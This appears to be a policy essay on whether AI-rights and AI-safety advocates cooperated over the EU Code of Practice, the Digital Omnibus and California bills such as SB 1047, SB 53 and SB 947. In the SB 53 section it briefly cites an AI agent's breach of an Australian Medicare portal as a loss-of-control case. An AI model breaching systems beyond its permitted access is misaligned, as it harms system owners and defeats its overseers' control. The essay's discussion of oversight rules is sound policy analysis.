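The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, replied within a week. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's definition mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and that the Act's explanatory text gives bias and discrimination as examples. The explanatory text links systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A bias that is tolerable in an obscure model may be much more serious in one that thousands of companies build on.

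CDT also disputed the drafters' factual premise. It cited research that found larger language models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even though they understand the dialect better. If that research is right, some discrimination gets worse as models get larger.

Its reply on the other laws was very detailed:

- Most of the Act's fundamental-rights duties apply to AI systems, not to the models inside them. A product built on a risky model may not count as high-risk at all, and if it does, its maker may be unable to change the model.
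- Regulators were still working out how the GDPR applies to AI models, and would judge case by case whether a model falls under it.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies only to designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

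The drafters' reading of "specific" was reasonable, because the word must have some effect. The research on dialect shows that a harm can grow with a model's size, but that doesn't quite make it specific to the most capable models. Still, CDT was right that the other laws left large gaps. The drafters' reading also leads to an odd result, which Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues illustrate with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek, R1 used too little computing power to reach the Act's threshold, but the EU could still classify it as a systemic risk because so many people use it. DeepSeek could then sign the Code and leave the model's harmful biases alone, even though the model's wide use was the reason for regulating it.

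### The joint letter

In late March, organisations from both sides protested together in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President, with 16 signatories. Most were advocates focused on present harms or digital rights, such as CDT Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's organisation 5Rights. Two work on the risks of advanced AI: The Future Society and Pour Demain, a think tank active in Switzerland and Brussels.

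The signatories warned that the optional list would also weaken other safeguards. Outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had chosen, and companies building products on the model would receive less information about the rest. The signatories also disputed the drafters' argument that the Code should be easy to follow because it resembled safety frameworks many companies already used. They wrote that all but one of those frameworks made no meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. This suggests that loss of control had stayed on the compulsory list partly because the leading companies had already written policies about such risks, so keeping it required relatively little extra work from them.

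The letter asked for additions to the compulsory list and did not ask the drafters to remove anything, although others were proposing removals. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, wrote in *EU AI Act* (2025) that loss of control as defined in the draft was closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It suggested at least moving that risk to the optional list, along with manipulation and biological and similar weapons, partly because small developers had no established way to test for them. One of its researchers, Irene Solaiman, had co-written the April 2023 brief with Gebru and Kak. Present-harms groups could have asked for the same removals and argued that discrimination deserved a place on the compulsory list more.

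The two safety-minded signatories took a modest risk. Their own concern was safely in the draft, but the Code was voluntary and companies were threatening not to sign if its rules became too strict, so adding fundamental rights might have lost them the commitments they cared about most. But The Future Society had long worked on both kinds of harm, and the Future of Life Institute did not sign. The letter is good evidence that some organisations were willing to cooperate, though two signatures are too few to show that the whole safety camp was.

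The Act's own negotiators had also intervened, in a letter to Virkkunen published on 25 March. Seven current and former members of the European Parliament, from four political groups, signed it, as did Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states during Spain's presidency. They said they had never intended to make these assessments voluntary. They argued that the drafters had confused how the Act identifies models with systemic risk with which risks providers must assess. A model qualifies because of its capabilities or reach, but its provider must then assess every systemic risk it poses, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

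Legislators' later explanations of their intentions cannot settle what a law means, and a court would give more weight to the text. But these legislators' explanation solves the problem of models like R1, and it came from politicians ranging from the centre-right to the Greens.

### What changed in the final Code

The final version appeared on 10 July 2025. The table compares the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* with the third draft.

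| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks every provider must assess** | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same four |
| **Place of fundamental rights** | On a list "for potential consideration" | One of five types of risk that providers must look for |
| **How providers find other risks** | They select a risk if it is reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | They compile a list, drawing on examples that include discrimination and privacy, then analyse it and decide which risks are systemic |
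| **Link to high-impact capabilities** | A condition for any additional risk | Still an "essential" characteristic; reach is a contributing one |
| **Limits on acceptable risk** | Tiers compulsory for the four, optional for others | Tiers for the four; tiers or other suitable criteria for every other risk identified |
| **Report to the AI Office** | Must document which risks the provider selected | Must also describe how it looked for risks of all five types |
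| **Serious incidents that infringe fundamental-rights law** | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days |
| **Staff who report risks** | A commitment not to retaliate against them | Non-retaliation is only an example of a "healthy risk culture" |
| **Publishing safety documents** | Only where necessary to assess and mitigate risks | Essentially unchanged |

The main gain was procedural. Suppose a company's model gives worse answers to people who write in a minority dialect. Under the third draft, the company could have decided that this had nothing to do with advanced capabilities and considered it no further. Under the final Code, it must consider discrimination when it lists possible risks, analyse the risk and describe the process to the AI Office, which can question its account. The company can still conclude that the risk is not systemic, because the Code keeps the test that CDT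 objected to.

The final Code also added risks from concentrated power to the examples, which might interest people worried about gradual disempowerment. Providers must consider whether a model could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights, and whether it tends to disregard them.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Torchio and Goodger welcomed the end of the ranking of risks, but they were wrong to write that the final version does not distinguish between systemic risks, since an appendix still singles out the same four. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the text more accurately, writing that providers must always assess those four and are also expected to identify others, including risks to fundamental rights. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the human-rights organisation WITNESS found the final version more balanced than the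 earlier drafts but remained concerned that the Commission had put companies' interests ahead of stronger rights protections.

It is hard to know how much of the gain came from the joint letter. Several protests came within days of each other, and the same people were behind some of them. Laura Lazaro Cabrera worked for CDT Europe, David Evan Harris had signed the joint letter, and Laura Caroli had spent ten years advising Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiators. The negotiators' letter probably had the most influence, because in it they questioned whether the Commission could lawfully accept such a Code. The protesters were all working against strong pressure for weaker rules from companies and the US administration.

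Loss-of-control advocates lost nothing through the change, because the risk they cared about stayed on the compulsory list. It was also defined more clearly, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Most Western providers publicly supported the Code or said they would, and by September only one of the largest companies had refused to sign. So in this case at least, giving fundamental rights a firmer place did not drive the companies away.

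Both groups lost the separate commitment to protect whistleblowers, who might expose a biased model as easily as an uncontrollable one. Providers also do not have to give the AI Office a full report until they release a model, so the rule does little about dangerous systems that a company uses only internally. Torchio and Goodger thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their contributions. They want the next review, due by 2027, to require earlier reports, restore the whistleblower protections and add discrimination to the list of risks. Discrimination is already among the examples, so adding it would achieve little unless it joined the four risks that every provider must assess.

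## Did the two groups cooperate when the EU reopened its rules?

The two groups cooperated only briefly. In July 2025 The Future Society joined 42 other organisations in asking the European Commission not to delay or reopen the AI Act. The Future Society, Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute signed neither of the two large joint letters that followed. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's human-oversight duties by a year or more. Cooperation should have been fairly easy, because both groups only had to defend an existing law.

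### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a law amending the AI Act. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider plan to simplify the EU's digital rules. The European Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for many high-risk systems would have begun to apply.

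Parliament presented the changes as a way to help companies while keeping the Act's main provisions. This is partly true of human oversight. The adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the wording of Article 14 but changes when it applies and to which systems.

| | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit** | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 | Delay |
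| **High-risk duties for AI in regulated products** | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 | Delay |
| **AI in machinery** | Under the AI Act's high-risk rules | Under machinery law, with new AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 | Removal from the high-risk rules, with a promised replacement |
| **Public registration of systems in listed uses that the provider considers not high-risk** | Required | Required, but with less information | Partial removal |
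| **AI literacy of staff** | Organisations must ensure a sufficient level | Organisations must take measures to support it, but need not guarantee any specific level | Weaker duty |
| **Duties for general-purpose AI models** | In force since August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | The same | Almost none |

For some systems the delay may turn into a permanent exemption. The Act already exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules applied, unless their design later changed significantly. The Omnibus keeps this exemption and delays its cut-off date along with the rules. If a company starts selling a CV-sorting tool in November 2027, neither the company nor the employers who use the tool will have to follow the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes its design, and the company may keep selling identical copies after the deadline. Systems intended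 for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, so a benefits agency cannot rely on the exemption forever, though a bank might be able to. Most software changes often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which changes regulators consider significant.

Machinery is the clearest case of removal. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault. They argue that machinery law has no equivalent to the AI Act's safeguards and that workers' protection will be uncertain until the Commission writes some.

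If the Commission meets its deadline, the limbo will not delay the rules for machinery beyond the AI Act's rules for other products, which will not apply before August 2028 either. The list of provisions that the Commission must carry over is more worrying, because it includes Article 14 but omits Article 26, which requires deployers to appoint competent overseers with real authority. Employers have general duties to keep workplaces safe, but these do not specifically require anyone to have the authority to overrule an AI system.

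The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit specific requirements, possibly including Article 14, for AI in other regulated products such as medical devices, but only where the law on those products gives equal or better protection. The Commission must decide by August 2027.

The registration duty survived in a weaker form. A provider may decide that a system used for one of the listed purposes is not high-risk, and the Commission had proposed that such providers no longer have to register. Parliament and the member states restored the duty, but they dropped the list of countries where the system is on sale and the summary of the provider's grounds for exempting itself from the public record. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment, but journalists and claimants' lawyers cannot see it in the database.

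Legislators weakened the AI literacy duty even though it had applied since February 2025. The duty was meant to give people who work with AI enough knowledge to use it properly, which matters for anyone expected to resist automation bias. Article 26 will still require trained overseers for high-risk systems, but not until it takes effect.

### Missing standards and the case for delay

Supporters of the delay had a good practical argument. A company that follows the EU's official technical standards can presume it complies with the parts of the Act they cover, but hardly any of these standards exist. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026). The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, two months after the high-risk duties would have begun.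 Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and procedures for checking compliance.

Companies can comply without standards, but they would have to interpret broad legal requirements themselves and hope that a regulator later agreed, which could be expensive for a small firm. European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) complained on behalf of start-ups about duplicate documentation and assessments, and about inconsistent enforcement across member states. FEDIL's *Position paper Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from Luxembourg's business federation, argued more broadly that companies cannot compete globally under overlapping rules and unpredictable timelines. Ireland's government told the other member states that fixed extensions were essential for legal certainty, according to comments published by the Council of the EU (2026). The Commission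 had wanted to tie the new dates to the arrival of the standards, but the final law sets fixed dates.

Critics replied that industry had helped create the problem it wanted relief from. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) blamed most of the delay on industry representatives, who are heavily involved in writing the standards. That may be right, but a small company that had no part in the drafting would still have had to comply without standards.

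Critics also said the Commission had chosen the wrong remedy. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a summary of a joint analysis by nine organisations, argues that the Commission should have provided guidance, resources and timely standards, and that it reopened the law without a proper impact assessment. The European consumer organisation BEUC called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). AlgorithmWatch and its partners also point out that organisations already use AI in workplaces, schools, policing and public services, so the delay will leave people without safeguards, including human oversight, for longer.

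This reply is most convincing for deployers' duties. A maker may need a technical standard to know how accurate or robust a system must be, but an employer can choose a competent person, train her and let her overrule the software without one. She could do less if the maker had not yet built in proper controls, but the missing standards don't justify letting her employer wait until December 2027 to appoint her.

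Some who consider the Act too strict were also dissatisfied with the Omnibus. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. She has a point about the postponement, since most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026, and another missed deadline would revive the same argument for delay.

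A few changes addressed the concerns of present-harms advocates. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Omnibus also lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. AlgorithmWatch and its partners object that this could make the use of such data routine. But auditors may be unable to detect discrimination if they don't know which group each applicant belongs to. Present-harms advocates want both privacy and evidence of discrimination, and here they had to choose between them to some extent.

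### Who signed the joint letters

The signatories of the July 2025 letter opposed any attempt to delay or reopen the Act, at a time when some governments were discussing whether to "stop the clock" on it. Four months later, just before the Commission published its proposal, 127 organisations signed Amnesty International's *Joint statement* against the whole digital package, including changes to data-protection law and to the rules on tracking people's devices. In a letter published by EDRi in April 2026, 41 organisations asked Parliament and the member states, which were preparing to negotiate the final text, to reject the AI Omnibus on both procedural and substantive grounds.

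| | July 2025 | November 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Organisations** | 43 | 127 | 41 |
| **Subject** | AI Act and wider digital rules | All the main digital laws | AI Act |
| **July signatories who signed** | 43 | 33 | 20 |
| **The Future Society** | Yes | No | No |
| **Pour Demain** | No | No | No |
| **Future of Life Institute** | No | No | No |
| **CDT Europe** | Yes | Yes | No |
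| **BEUC** | Yes | No | No |

The lists are weak evidence that the safety camp stopped cooperating. More than half of the organisations that signed in July did not sign in April, and most of those that dropped out work on rights, consumer protection or public services. BEUC is missing from both later lists, yet it sent the Commission its own objections, including to the delay, in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An organisation may fail to sign because it dislikes one paragraph, prefers to write its own submission or didn't see the email in time.

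The November list is slightly more informative, because The Future Society was among the ten of the 43 July signatories that did not sign again. But the November statement covered privacy, online tracking and the environmental impact of AI, so an organisation that works mainly on AI governance had a fairly obvious reason not to sign.

The lists are better evidence about July. The Future Society and CDT Europe had protested together over the Code of Practice that spring, and they were willing to do so again over the whole Act. But only one of the 43 organisations focused on loss of control, so even at its high point the campaign was mostly a coalition of groups concerned with present harms.

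None of the three letters mentions the human-oversight duty in Article 14. The signatories defended the Act in general and some specific provisions, such as the public database and the powers of equality and human-rights bodies to obtain documents. This suggests that they did not come together over human oversight, even though it was among the duties the EU was about to postpone.

### Where the loss-of-control organisations put their effort

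The Future of Life Institute runs a widely used website about the AI Act. On its Omnibus page, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the institute provides the full legal text under a short summary and takes no position. If the institute or The Future Society campaigned against the final proposal, they did so without much publicity, though they may have lobbied in private.

Their priorities are a plausible explanation. In July 2025 nobody outside the Commission could be sure which parts of the Act it would try to delay. The duties for general-purpose models were due to apply on 2 August, less than four weeks after the letter, and a general pause could have stopped them. The Commission then focused its delay on high-risk systems. The only amendment to the chapter on general-purpose models concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The duties for these models became enforceable on schedule,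 as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

Loss-of-control advocates even gained from the Omnibus, which gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Exceptions include regulated products and some police and border uses. The office can demand access to such a system, inspect company premises, impose fines and order a system off the market. This system-level oversight reaches much further than the stop button in Article 14.

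There is some evidence that the safety camp focused on general-purpose models. Experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute had contributed to Torchio and Goodger's proposals for a stronger Code. But this focus is inferred from what they worked on, and none of these organisations has publicly explained its absence from the later letters. They have small staffs, and a group worried about a sudden loss of control would reasonably spend its time on the rules for the most capable models.

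That choice makes less sense for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment. The delay covers hiring, credit, education and public benefits, where organisations are already handing decisions to AI. An office that cuts its experienced caseworkers in 2026 cannot easily get them back when the oversight duty takes effect in December 2027. If loss-of-control advocates took Kulveit and colleagues' argument as a guide to lobbying, the Omnibus should have been one of their main concerns.

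### Could a fuller alliance have changed the result?

A larger alliance would probably not have stopped the delay. Even if all 174 members who abstained had voted against the Omnibus, it would have passed by 423 votes to 231, so opponents would also have had to win over nearly a hundred of its supporters. Well before the vote, *AI Omnibus* reported that a majority of lawmakers favoured a delay, and the member states wanted one too. Supporters also had an advantage in timing, because by June rejecting the Omnibus would have meant that the high-risk rules applied within weeks, with no standards finished.

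The details of the law were easier to change than the delay. The Commission's plan to abolish the registration duty met organised resistance. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) describes an appeal in February 2026 from 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals. Parliament and the member states both rejected the plan. Parliament had also proposed broad changes to the rules for AI in products, which the April signatories said would weaken protection in medicine. The talks stalled over these product rules in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and the final law took only machinery out of the high-risk regime. We can't tell how much of this was the campaigners' doing, since governments had their own reasons to disagree, but legislators who were determined to grant a delay still gave way on particular provisions.

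An alliance might therefore have achieved more with narrower demands. It could have accepted later dates for the technical requirements but insisted that deployers appoint trained overseers from August 2026, as originally planned. It could also have asked for an end date to the exemption for older private-sector systems, and for Article 26 to carry over into the new law on machinery. Present-harms advocates would have wanted these changes to protect applicants and workers, and people worried about gradual disempowerment would have wanted them to keep skilled staff in place. The April signatories instead asked for outright rejection. This was consistent with their view that the whole process was illegitimate, but it gave sympathetic legislators little to negotiate with.

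It is less clear what the loss-of-control organisations would have added besides a few more names. They might have reached politicians tired of hearing from rights groups. Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) had described coalitions in Parliament as fracturing, so some members may have been open to persuasion. The organisations would also have taken a risk, because governments could have responded by asking why the general-purpose duties should not be delayed too.

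Staying out of the Omnibus fight also carries a risk for loss-of-control advocates. The Commission is planning a wider "fitness check" of the cumulative effect of its digital laws, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), rights groups warn that the Omnibus has emboldened industry lobbyists and set a precedent for that review. In the United States, proposals for pre-emption have threatened both groups' laws at once, but the EU can reopen its rules one chapter at a time. If it next reopens the chapter on general-purpose models, loss-of-control advocates will need help from organisations that largely fought the Omnibus without them.

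## Have the two groups backed each other's bills in US states?

Some unions and present-harms groups have supported state bills about the most advanced AI, but there is little sign that loss-of-control groups have supported bills about automated decisions. The best evidence comes from California, where organisations register their positions on bills and legislative committees publish them.

State legislators have worked on two kinds of AI bills. Frontier bills regulate the developers of the most capable AI models, and automated-decision bills regulate the use of AI in decisions about people, such as hiring, housing, credit or care. In California, the legislature passed an ambitious bill of each kind. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both and, about a year after each veto, signed a narrower bill of the same kind.

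### Frontier bills

Of all these bills, SB 1047 would have given people the most direct control over an AI model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, describes the June 2024 version. Developers would have had to be able to shut down a model's training, the finished model and any modified copies they controlled. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, get a certificate from an outside auditor before releasing a model.

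The shutdown duty alarmed people who publish AI models openly, because a developer cannot switch off a copy that somebody else has downloaded. The committee therefore limited the duty to copies the developer controls. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), writing for a coalition of trade associations, still objected that the bill's requirements were vague, that its penalties were harsh, and that it regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications".

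Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed the bill. He wrote that it took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, that smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that the public might get a false sense of security. A present-harms advocate could have written much of this. But a year later, Newsom also vetoed a union-backed bill about critical decisions.

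The successor, SB 53, has no shutdown duty. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The main role for people outside the company is therefore to read reports as officials. The bill does not require developers to provide any particular kind of oversight. The phrase "no meaningful human oversight" appears only in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers AI that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime unsupervised.

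Legislators also weakened SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. They removed compulsory audits and whistleblower protection for contractors, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so loss of control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. The law was written partly to detect loss of control, but OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, one of the best examples so far, would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the agent is not known to have deceived its developer.

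Anthropic supported SB 53, saying it would formalise what Anthropic and other leading companies already did. The company contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. As with the EU's Code of Practice, a duty was easier to pass once companies had voluntarily adopted something like it. Newsom signed SB 53 in autumn 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*.

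New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required a safety plan, protected whistleblowers and gave developers 72 hours to report a critical incident. Its fines were much higher than SB 53's, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators.

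### Automated-decision bills

Colorado passed the first broad state law of this kind in 2024. It lets people appeal an adverse decision about something important, such as a job or a loan, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, legislators postponed its start by five months, to the end of June 2026, according to StateScoop.

The privacy organisation EPIC (2025) points out that California's AB 1018 follows a similar model. Its sponsors were SEIU California, which represents service workers, and TechEquity, which campaigns on technology's effects on work and housing. Early versions combined both kinds of oversight by requiring developers to evaluate their systems and submit to outside audits, and by allowing the people affected to appeal.

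The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025. In September its supporters accepted amendments that excluded generative AI, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1018*. Even so, the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, postponed it until 2026 to allow further talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents, LAist reported. She said in her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) that the pause was "not a retreat".

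By August 2026, AB 1018 no longer required impact assessments or audits. Companies now generally had to disclose a decision and allow an appeal only if the outcome was adverse, and they had 30 days instead of five to send certain notices. In *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), the Orange County Business Council called these changes "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill because of compliance costs and the risk of lawsuits. The bill was ready for a final Senate vote on 30 August, the day before the session ended. CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026) records no such vote, so the bill appears to have died.

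The unions did better with a narrower bill about the workplace. Their first attempt, SB 7, would have required employers to disclose their use of automated systems to workers and job applicants, and barred them from relying mainly on customer ratings. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He accepted that employers could misuse such systems, but objected to requiring notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and argued that customer ratings could help an employer reward good work.

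SB 947, the 2026 version, drops those provisions and gives the human reviewer more power. The June version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. Deactivation means that a driver on an app loses access to work. If an employer relied *primarily* on the system, a person had to investigate independently. The employer could not use output that it was unable to corroborate or that the reviewer found inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the version the legislature passed still required human corroboration.

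This comes fairly close to what critics of token oversight want, because the reviewer has to find evidence beyond the score. But the duty to investigate depends on how much the employer says it relied on the system. An employer who calls the score one factor among several might not have to investigate, and the worker would find that claim hard to disprove. The duty also does not cover hiring.

CalChamber led the opposition to SB 947 and complained of "overly broad definitions", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, the last day he could act on it.

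Union pressure is part of the explanation. Newsom is expected to run for president, and labour leaders had warned him that his treatment of nine AI bills would affect their support. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he signed seven. The two he vetoed would have protected health-care workers. AI safety organisations have no comparable membership to offer a candidate, which may help explain why the frontier AI legislation ended with a reporting law while the unions won a requirement for a human reviewer.

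Another of the new laws might interest people worried about gradual disempowerment. It requires employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). This would make some handovers of work to AI visible, though it would not prevent them.

### Who supported what

The table compares positions on four California bills, taken from the committee analyses of SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 947, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018*, and EPIC's statement about AB 1018. Each position is as of the date of its source, and a dash means only that no position is known.

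| Organisation | Main concern or role | SB 1047 (frontier) | SB 53 (frontier) | AB 1018 (decisions) | SB 947 (decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Center for AI Safety Action Fund** | Loss of control | Sponsor | – | – | – |
| **Future of Life Institute** | Loss of control | – | Support | – | – |
| **The Future Society** | Loss of control and present harms | Support | – | – | – |
| **Redwood Research** | Loss of control | Support | Support | – | – |
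| **Encode Justice** | Youth group, both concerns | Sponsor | Sponsor | – | – |
| **Economic Security California Action** | Economic justice | Sponsor | Sponsor | – | – |
| **SEIU California** | Union | Support | Support | Sponsor | – |
| **California Federation of Labor Unions** | Union federation | – | Support | – | Sponsor |
| **TechEquity Action** | Present harms | – | Support | Sponsor | Support |
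| **Electronic Frontier Foundation** | Digital rights | Support if amended | – | – | Support |
| **Oakland Privacy** | Privacy | Support if amended | Support | – | – |
| **EPIC** | Privacy | – | – | Support | – |
| **Common Sense Media** | Children and families | – | Support | – | – |
| **Anthropic** | AI developer | – | Support | – | – |
| **CalChamber** | Business | Oppose | Oppose unless amended | Oppose | Oppose |
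| **TechNet** | Technology industry | Oppose | Oppose unless amended | – | Oppose |
| **Chamber of Progress** | Technology industry | Oppose | Oppose | – | Oppose |

An organisation counts as a supporter on both tracks if it supported at least one frontier bill (SB 1047 or SB 53) and at least one automated-decision bill (AB 1018 or SB 947). Supporters of the frontier bills come from the full registered lists, which have just under 40 supporters for SB 1047 and 54 for SB 53 (after merging three entries that appear to be Encode under different names). Supporters of the automated-decision bills are the sponsors and others named as supporters in the documents behind the table.

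Three organisations meet this test:

- **Unions:** two (SEIU California and the California Federation of Labor Unions).
- **Present-harms groups:** one (TechEquity Action).
- **Loss-of-control groups:** none.
- **Consumer and children's groups:** none.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation comes close, but it would have supported SB 1047 only with amendments.

These figures are minimums, so loss-of-control groups could have supported either bill even though the count shows none. Forty-eight organisations joined EPIC's letter for AB 1018, but the count includes only the few named above. The registered list for SB 947 has only five supporters and omits the federation that sponsored the bill.

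Even a complete list would not show why an organisation was missing. The Future of Life Institute is absent from the June 2024 list for SB 1047, although the bill dealt with the dangers the institute campaigns about. As with the EU's joint letters, an organisation may have objected to one clause or sent its views elsewhere. Absence from a list is therefore weak evidence of indifference and even weaker evidence of hostility.

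Businesses took positions on both kinds of bill more often than advocates did. Nine business organisations opposed both SB 947 and at least one frontier bill, counting those that would have accepted an amended version. The comparison is a little unfair, because the list of SB 947's opponents is much fuller than the list of its supporters, but it fits the idea that the two groups of advocates have opponents in common.

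CalChamber's record also casts doubt on the business lobby's argument that SB 1047 regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. CalChamber later opposed SB 947, which regulates an application, because the bill also covered low-risk uses. The two objections are compatible, since CalChamber could sincerely want a law that covers only high-risk uses. But it also led the opposition to AB 1018, which was about decisions with serious consequences, so legislators had reason to doubt that better targeting would satisfy it.

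### Why unions and others crossed over

Organisations explain why they support or oppose a bill far more often than why they ignore one. In these documents, none of the loss-of-control groups in the table said why it stayed out, and neither the Electronic Frontier Foundation nor Oakland Privacy said what it wanted changed in SB 1047. The reasons for cooperating are better documented.

Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 1047 because it wanted to hold large technology companies accountable. Its director, Teri Olle, complained in a California State Senate press release of their "outsized influence and unchecked power". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor, encouraged such support. Its policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, told KQED that people could support the bill without finding it plausible that an AI would wake up and kill everyone. The sponsors had an incompletely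 theorised agreement, meaning they could back the same bill without sharing the same reasons.

The alliance grew with SB 53. SEIU California was the only union on the June 2024 list of SB 1047's supporters. A year later, the statewide labour federation and a council of iron workers also supported SB 53, along with children's organisations such as Common Sense Media and ParentsTogether Action. Oakland Privacy moved from conditional support for SB 1047 to full support for SB 53.

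SB 53 offered these groups something even if they had no view on whether AI might escape human control. It protected employees who report danger, which unions have an obvious interest in. It also gave three of the 14 seats on a body planning a public computing cluster for AI research to labour organisations, and another three to people such as ethicists and consumer advocates. But SB 1047 had also protected whistleblowers and planned a public cluster, so those provisions cannot explain all of the growth. The sponsors also had another year to recruit allies, and SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047.

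Unions are also well placed to mediate between the two groups because they can easily use both arguments. They want a person to check a dismissal because the software may be wrong, and they want employers to keep control of the software. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 947, argued that "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around". He was talking about workplace discipline, but someone worried about losing control of AI could say the same about a frontier model.

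Unions, however, put their members' jobs first. The rule they won covers discipline and dismissal, but not a tenant's application or a patient's claim. Consumer and children's groups have their own priorities. If present-harms advocates leave the bargaining to unions, they may get strong rules for workers and weak ones for everyone else, which is roughly what happened in California in 2026.

### What may have kept loss-of-control groups away

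Loss-of-control groups had some understandable reasons to stay out of the fights over automated decisions. In 2025, legislators excluded generative AI, the technology these groups worry about most, from AB 1018. That left mainly software that scores, sorts or recommends, and a safety researcher might reasonably have felt that other people knew more about it.

Automated-decision bills also attract more opponents than frontier bills, which bind only a handful of developers. SB 947 binds almost every employer in California. About 55 organisations opposed it or wanted it amended, including counties, cities, hospitals, school administrators, Uber and Lyft, compared with nine for SB 53. A small safety organisation that joined the campaign for SB 947 would have gained many opponents who had not objected to its own bill.

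These reasons are weaker for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment. SB 947 gives an employer a reason to keep someone who can investigate a worker's conduct without the software's help and refuse to act on its recommendation. That ability is a small part of the human capacity that Kulveit and colleagues fear society will lose, and a rule for frontier developers does nothing to preserve it in ordinary workplaces.

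Outside audits were probably the best opportunity for the two groups to help each other. Both had asked for independent testing since at least 2023. The committee Bauer-Kahan chairs made outside audits compulsory in SB 1047, and her own AB 1018 originally required them too. Yet SB 53 lost its audit requirement in September 2025, and AB 1018 lost its own by the following August. SEIU California and TechEquity were in both coalitions but could not save the audits in either bill. The opposition was so strong that more support for AB 1018 from the safety side might not have changed that.

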